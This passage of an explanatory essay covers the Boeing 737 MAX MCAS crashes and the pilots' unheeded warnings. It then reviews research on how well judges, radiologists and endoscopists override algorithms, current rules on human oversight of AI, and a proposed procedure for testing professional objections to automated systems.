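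It is unclear how much the unions influenced this. EASA says the result matched its expectations, and the study gave it reasons independent of the unions. But EASA found the subject sensitive enough to keep the researchers out of public events, and Rouwhorst describes rising criticism of the concept during the project. Pilots' associations also sat in the consultation group alongside the manufacturers.

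Pilots' reluctance may also have weakened the evidence. The A320 researchers wanted ten crews but recruited only five in ten months, although unions forwarded the invitation. The likely reasons they list include the subject's political sensitivity, the long session at an awkward hour and the lack of pay. The A350 experiment paid each pilot €500 and filled 18 places. A union that asks for proof before any change has good reason to encourage its members to take part in the tests.

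The delay costs airlines whatever they would have saved on relief pilots, and may cost passengers a little in fares. Nobody goes without a flight because of it, whereas a delay in medicine may leave a patient without a useful drug or scan. The makers could shorten the delay by giving independent researchers the details of their systems.

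## The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilots' warnings between two crashes

Boeing had not told pilots of the 737 MAX about software that could repeatedly push the nose down, so they could not object to it in advance, as European pilots could with single-pilot cruise. After a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American Airlines pilots' union met with Boeing, pointed to the software and asked for faster action. The aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

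### The software and the missing page in the manual

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise further when it already pointed well above the oncoming air, a position known as a high angle of attack. If the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre the control column also went slack, although American rules require a smooth feel.

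Boeing dealt with this through the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, explains its workings and history:

1. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose. MCAS read only one of them at a time.
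2. If that sensor showed a high angle while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds.
3. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches for the electric trim, which adjusts the stabiliser. MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.
4. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disabled the electric trim.

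A single faulty sensor could therefore set off MCAS over and over again.

Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 an employee wrote that if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power, Boeing asked the FAA to let it drop MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Boeing points out that it told regulators and customers about MCAS by name many times. But an international panel of regulators found that the FAA received the information in fragments, spread over disconnected groups, which made the implications hard to see.

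Some Boeing staff had identified risks in MCAS. In 2016 one asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down at once. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took about four seconds to respond when MCAS malfunctioned, but another took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

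### Two flights of the same aircraft

On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX that had been in service for two months. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, the replacement was 21 degrees out and the installation test missed the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook in a false stall warning, speed and altitude warnings came on, and MCAS pushed the nose down.

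The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) reports that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was wrong and told the crew how to disable the system. He did what unions had once said a third crew member would do. The crew saved the plane by using the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta. Afterwards they reported some of the faults, but not the shaking column or their use of the switches.

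The next morning two other pilots took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor. KNKT's timeline shows how the alarms misled them. About a minute and a half after take-off began, the captain asked the first officer for the checklist for unreliable airspeed readings. The first officer took nearly four minutes to find it and start reading, and the checklist did not deal with the stabiliser. Meanwhile the captain trimmed the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew never used the cutout switches, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

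Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches, and neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later explained that using a name that was not in the manuals could confuse crews in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked. Most MAX pilots first learned then that it existed.

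### The meeting in Fort Worth

On 27 November, Boeing officials visited the Allied Pilots Association, the union that represents American Airlines' 15,000 pilots. The union recorded the meeting. American had 24 MAX aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash.

The pilots' first complaint was about secrecy. "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane," one said of the Lion Air crew. Another, in CBS News' *Recording*, called pilots the last line of defence and said they needed the knowledge. Michael Michaelis, an American Airlines pilot, wanted Boeing to press the FAA for a further emergency directive, according to a news report reposted by Ethiopanorama. The changes the pilots wanted could have temporarily grounded the MAX, Nordot reports.

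Boeing's officials answered that nobody had yet concluded MCAS was the only cause. They promised software changes in perhaps six weeks, but did not want to "rush and do a crappy job", according to TIME. One said MCAS did not depend on a single sensor alone, because the trained pilot was part of the system and would step in. SouthGATV's *Audio reveals pilots angrily confronting Boeing about 737 Max feature* quotes an official who doubted that knowing about MCAS would have changed the outcome and said a pilot might see such a failure once in a million miles.

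That last figure was probably a loose way of saying "almost never", but a failure that is rare for one pilot can be frequent across a fleet. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service when the Lion Air jet crashed. If each flew 3,000 miles a day, a failure that happened once in a million miles would occur somewhere in the fleet every day or two.

Professional self-interest explains little of what the pilots asked for, since MCAS replaced no pilots and a grounding would have reduced their flying hours. The Southwest Airlines pilots' union, which had agreed to fly the MAX shortly before the crashes, sued Boeing after the plane was grounded, according to a court filing by Boeing (2025).

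The union was much milder in public than in the meeting. Its president, Dan Carey, thanked the officials for being candid. Two days later, Intelligent Aerospace's *Air Lion aftermath* (2018) quoted a union official who called the meeting productive and said Boeing had an "aggressive agenda" for dealing with the pilots' concerns. Other pilots and passengers did not hear the recording until May 2019, after the second crash. The union may have reasonably expected a fix within weeks, but its public statement took pressure off Boeing.

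### What the FAA calculated

The union's objection was specific enough to test by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, feeding MCAS a false sensor reading with all the resulting alarms, and timing the crews' response. The pilots could not design that test properly because they did not have Boeing's data, and they did not know about the 2012 result. The FAA had the power to demand both the data and the result.

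Instead, the FAA estimated the risk on paper. In its analysis of 3 December, it assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the fix by July 2019.

A rough calculation shows why waiting for the fix could look acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Around 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would total about 230 aircraft-years, which gives a 1 in 40 chance of a crash before the fix. But if half of all crews failed, instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times higher, or slightly more than one.

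The FAA already had some evidence against its assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle this failure. It knew of two flights where the failure had occurred. One had crashed, and the crew of the other had needed an extra pilot's help. If the assumption were right, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. Two flights are very few, and other crews might have coped without reporting the problem, as the first Lion Air crew coped but reported only part of it. Still, the FAA had good reason to run a simulator test before relying on the figure.

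In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS only by reading about it. It still held that leaving MCAS out of the manual had been justified. In February the FAA's safety chief told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate Boeing's proposal but warned that it might not be enough.

On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated four times on a false sensor reading. China, Britain, Australia and others grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA put the burden of proof on those who wanted the aircraft grounded and said it had no data to justify doing so. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after Boeing showed that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage indicated the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps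 were up, the setting in which MCAS operates.

### Should the crews have coped?

Boeing and the FAA maintained that a false MCAS activation was a form of runaway stabiliser, for which every 737 pilot had a procedure. The record of the two Lion Air crews lends this view some support. Fortune (2018) noted that the crew of the flight that crashed kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes, and that the previous crew landed safely with the same failures. Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator and airline pilot, wanted to know why one crew coped and the next did not.

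| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air, 29 October | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the cockpit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Boeing had told airlines about MCAS | No | No | Yes |
| Crew switched off the electric trim | Yes | No | Yes, then switched it back on |
| Deaths | 0 | 189 | 157 |

The Ethiopian flight is the hardest case for this view. The crew used the cutout switches, but then could not turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air, and switched the stabiliser's electric power back on. They had also left the engines at take-off thrust, which made the aircraft faster and the wheel harder to turn. The Boeing official in Fort Worth may therefore have been right that knowing about MCAS was not enough. But that point undermined Boeing's own case, which relied on the pilots as the backup.

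The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined all three flights and found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the moving stabiliser, but without the shaking column and other warnings that a bad sensor also sets off. The international panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the November directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not point clearly to MCAS.

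KNKT, the Indonesian investigation agency, found problems with the airline and the crew as well as the design. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* says that investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from its maintenance logs. KNKT also listed the second crew's difficulties in managing the flight. But it called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and recommended a redesign. A better crew might have saved either aircraft, but Boeing had promised a system that ordinary crews could handle.

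### The return to service

The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid and recommended only in January 2020.

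Carey testified in June 2019 that the software changes included many that his pilots had demanded in Fort Worth, though he still doubted that the proposed training was good enough. The pilots' objection therefore did change the system, but only after the second crash had grounded the plane. The FAA kept the hand wheel as it was, although the British pilots' union objected that in some emergencies both pilots might have to turn it together, leaving nobody free to read the checklist.

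In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command, and about what happens when it fails. This requirement addresses the fragmented disclosure of MCAS. After December 2022, the law also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without an alerting system that ranks warnings and guides the crew to the right checklist. Such a system might have helped the Lion Air first officer as he searched for his checklist.

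Two later versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, missed the deadline. Congress granted an exemption despite opposition from the American Airlines pilots' union, but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. The FAA has become slower to accept Boeing's software. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue*, report that the MAX 10's certification now depends on a federal safety review of its flight management software.

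## Designing human oversight that makes use of professional objections

Boeing relied on pilots to step in when the 737 MAX's software failed, and many rules on AI rely on human overseers in the same way. Studies have found that judges, doctors and others are, on average, poor at overriding machines.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether defendants in a large American city are released before trial. The law lets these judges consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. An algorithm scores both risks from facts such as earlier convictions and age at first arrest, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision, and also sees facts the algorithm ignores, such as a detailed description of the charges. Judges overrode 12% of the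 recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge who releases very few people will see little misconduct even if they predict it poorly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated what they would have done from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because defendants came before judges more or less at random.

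On average, the judges' overrides led to about 24 more people per 1,000 released missing court or facing a new arrest than under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes that the sample was only 62 judges, so this group is about six people.

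These few judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After a case involving someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they cut their release rate for other defendants by up to about 12 percentage points.

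The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups did not differ in years of experience. This is a problem for professions that present experience as proof that their members can check a machine.

The study may count some decisions as mistakes because the judges had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home. But the law forbids judges to weigh such aims, and the results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants. Most of the studies from other fields that Angelova and colleagues cite had similar findings. Managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse staff, and many doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) chose no better than chance. In one study that points the other way, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often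 than other patients did, perhaps because they know more.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are generally bad at judging when to override an algorithm. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored advice to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. But call screeners at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline narrowed the racial gap that their algorithm alone would have produced. Green also reports that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines. Overrides can therefore work as a check, but it isn't safe to assume that they will.

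### Radiologists, and when a reviewer helps

In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, but the radiologists did not read images better on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the data and found signs of automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Angelova and colleagues add that the predictions did help when the radiologists also had contextual information about the case.

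Radiologists seem to give software more weight as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change.

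The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good tool, or that they were busy and had stopped checking it. The steady death rate is mildly reassuring, but it is a crude way to detect missed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, the two groups cannot both have been right. A hospital could find out which group was right by asking radiologists to reread a sample of the flagged scans without seeing the software's answer.

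Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better on tasks where people had outperformed the AI and worse where the AI had outperformed people. TechDispatch (2025), a paper on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as a common mistake. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so it now outperforms people on more tasks.

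Overriding an automated system's decisions is less likely to improve its results when the system is already accurate. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. The reviewer then reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

- If the system gets 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 45 of the 900 good ones, for a net gain of 5.
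- If the system gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 10 and spoils 49 of the 980 good ones, for a net loss of 39.

As an automated system improves, a reviewer of unchanged skill has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. One remedy is to have an override send the case to a second person instead of settling it. A mistaken override would then cause a delay rather than a wrong decision. The delay matters little for a prescription renewal but might matter a lot for a patient with sepsis.

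### Whether the check lasts

A reviewer who is good at catching errors today may get worse at it after years of working with a machine that is usually right. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark polyps on the screen while the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI for colonoscopies in late 2021, but only on certain days. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

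Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that this extra workload may have caused the drop in detection. Most of the drop came from five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

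Budzyń and colleagues argue that such well-established skills would not change much in a few months, so time alone cannot explain the result. The same argument makes it less likely that the doctors lost their skill in three months. A change in attention is more plausible, because people can become less attentive much faster than they can lose a skill.

Some experiments support the attention theory. In one, software that marked polyps reduced doctors' eye movements during colonoscopy. In another, readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. Budzyń and colleagues cite both but warn that such early experiments need confirming on real patients.

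The journal printed several replies to the study. In a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer hunts for every polyp may spend that attention on inspecting the bowel wall more completely. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if a hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the software fails or misleads. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for better trials.

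A better trial appeared in June 2026, from a team that included Yuichi Mori, who also co-wrote the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

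| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The whole interval is above the Polish figure of 0.69, so the Norwegian trial probably rules out a loss that large, at least for bigger polyps. Its evidence on beginners is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection over three years in procedures done without the software.

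On balance, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks less likely than it did in 2025, though nobody has followed them for a decade. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. If a beginner practiced this way on real patients, they would find polyps in about 8 fewer patients out of every 100, going by the Norwegian figures. Using simulated cases would avoid most of these misses.

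### The rules in force

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some uses of face recognition and similar tools, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

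Nobody can enforce most of this yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

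Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find three weaknesses in how Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats automation bias. It requires that people be able to stay aware of the bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. The duty falls on the system's maker, although the bias arises in the hospital or office that uses the system. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier want the coming standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Article 14 also lets a person override the system without requiring anyone to check whether the override was right.

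California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, SB 1120, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is necessary. A licensed professional must still decide each patient's case individually, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that insurers also have disclosure and audit duties. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes other states moving to regulate the same decisions. The audits matter most, because a professional who has a long queue and whose employer saves money on refusals can approve the software's answers with little review.

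A doctor or nurse who disagrees with a hospital's own software has less protection. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 2575, a bill covering protection for clinicians who override such software and responsibility when they do not. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the state's other new laws leave professional judgement with clinicians but do not protect those who use it against an algorithm.

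Some nurses have won protection by contract instead, in New York and at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh. American union contracts usually let an outside arbitrator settle disputes, so a nurse punished for an override could get an independent hearing. But a contract covers one employer and expires after a few years. An unconditional right to override would also protect bad overrides, which were far more common than good ones among the bail judges. Nurses and doctors may be better at overriding, as the sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins suggest, but a hospital cannot know without recording outcomes.

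| Rule | What it gives the human reviewer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |
| California SB 1120 | The decision on whether a treatment is necessary | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| California AB 2575 | Protection for overriding clinical software | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
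| Contract at Allegheny General | Protection of nurses' clinical judgement | Ratified in October 2026 |

### How much review is enough

Rules that require human review seldom state what reviewers can conclude from finding no errors. Suppose doctors review 250 of a system's decisions and find no errors. By the rule of three, which also applied to the Sedasys trial, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250), or one decision in 83. At that rate, doctors would find no errors in 250 decisions about 5% of the time.

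That assumes the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2.4%, or one decision in 42. In general:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / (decisions × share reviewed × share of errors noticed)

Reviewing only a sample weakens the evidence in the same proportion. Utah plans to switch to sampling in the later phases of its pilot of AI prescription renewals.

| Decisions, none with a noticed error | Decisions reviewed | Limit if reviewers notice every error | Limit if they notice half |
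|---|---|---|---|
| 250, all reviewed | 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 250, 10% sampled | 25 | 12% | 24% |
| 2,500, 10% sampled | 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 10,000, 10% sampled | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

A 10% sample therefore needs ten times as many decisions to support the same conclusion. This is not a major obstacle for a busy system, and estimating a steady error rate by sampling takes little reviewing work.

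Checking only a 10% sample is a poor way to protect the people concerned, because it misses about nine in ten of the errors that a full review would catch. If reviewers take the sample afterwards, some patients will already have taken the wrong drug.

Sampling also reveals sudden faults slowly. If a software update raised the error rate to 2%, reviewers who checked everything would typically notice the first error after about 100 decisions, two of them wrong. With a 10% sample, it would take about 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A random sample can miss rare dangers entirely. If a risky drug made up 1% of renewals, a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals would include about one prescription for it. Reviewers should therefore check every case of the riskiest kinds and sample only the rest.

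All these figures depend on the share of errors that reviewers notice, which hardly anyone measures. A hospital could measure it by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers caught 20 of 40, the true share would probably lie between 35% and 65%, and the limit after 250 clean reviews between about 1.8% and 3.4%. Planted errors take up reviewers' time and may teach them to look only for that type of error, and the hospital has to make sure none reaches a patient. Even so, a rough measurement is much better than assuming reviewers notice everything.

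A hospital could also have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the system's. Budzyń and colleagues suggest such methods, which researchers call cognitive forcing, as a possible remedy for over-reliance. The drawback is that the reviewer then does most of the work that the software was meant to save.

### A procedure for handling an objection

Reviewers who check single decisions will miss faults they do not know to look for, so a regulator also needs a way to handle objections to the whole system. As an invented example, suppose pharmacists object that software is renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower the body's potassium, for patients whose potassium is already too low. The regulator could handle the objection in seven steps.

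1. The objectors name a failure that someone can test. "Patients with low potassium are getting renewals" qualifies, while "software cannot replace a pharmacist" does not. The weakness of this rule is that experienced people often sense trouble before they can say what it is, and junior staff may keep quiet if they have to write a precise complaint. The regulator should therefore also record vague complaints and look into them if several people make similar ones, but they should not be enough to pause the system.

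2. Both sides agree on a test, and on what result would settle the matter, before anyone sees data. Here they might give blood tests to the next 300 patients whose renewals the software approves, and uphold the objection if seven or more have low potassium. If the true rate were 1%, a result that high would occur about 3% of the time. If it were 4%, the test would miss the problem about 5% of the time. The danger is that the two sides agree on what is easy to measure instead of what matters, or never agree at all. If they have not agreed within a few weeks, the judge in step 4 should choose the test.

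3. The regulator sets a deadline. If the software renews this drug for 100 patients a month, the test takes three months. A deadline stops either side from winning by delay, but some harms take longer than that to appear. Interval breast cancers take two years, and a badly drafted will can take decades. For these the test has to use an early sign, such as an expert's reading of the will, which may be a poor guide to the eventual harm. The regulator also has to announce beforehand what will happen if the test is unfinished. The fairest rule is probably to decide against whichever side caused the delay.

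4. Someone with no stake judges the result. That rules out the company's own doctors, and also a board whose members would lose work. The difficulty is that most people who know enough have a stake. The regulator could recruit from another state or country, or let each side pick one expert and have those two pick a third. Since both sides have already agreed what result counts, the judge needs less expertise than the people who designed the test.

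5. The objectors' experts and the judge get the design data that bear on the named failure. The American Airlines pilots could not design a proper test of MCAS because Boeing had the data. Companies will reply, with some reason, that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps attackers, and that objectors may go fishing for new complaints. Confidentiality agreements and a limit to the named failure would answer most of this. For software that has learned its rules from examples, the design documents may explain little, and a log of what went in and what came out is more useful.

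6. The regulator can pause the system, as narrowly as possible, while the test runs. In the example, it would stop renewals of chlorthalidone and leave the other drugs alone. A pause makes sense when the expected harm of carrying on is greater than the expected benefit. Suppose that a sepsis alert saves two lives a month if it is sound and costs one if it is faulty. Pausing it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above two-thirds. The main argument against this power is that a profession could use it to block every new system. To prevent this, the pause should end at the deadline, and nobody should get a second one on the same grounds without new evidence.

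7. The organisations that use the system publish records of overrides, including how many there were, the reasons, and how often later evidence supported them. The records would help to show whose objections deserve attention, but they build up slowly. Telling a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time takes about 200 overrides, or most of a working year at one a day. Publishing individual results could also frighten people out of overriding at all, because a hospital or a patient's lawyer might use them. It would be better to publish totals for each site and give each reviewer their own results privately.

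Even good records don't show whether a refused renewal would have been safe. The bail study had to work around the same gap, since its records couldn't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A hospital could fill the gap by assigning cases to reviewers at random, much as the court assigned defendants to judges. This would take little effort for scans or prescription renewals that wait in a shared queue, but it would not work for a nurse who looks after the same patients for a whole shift.
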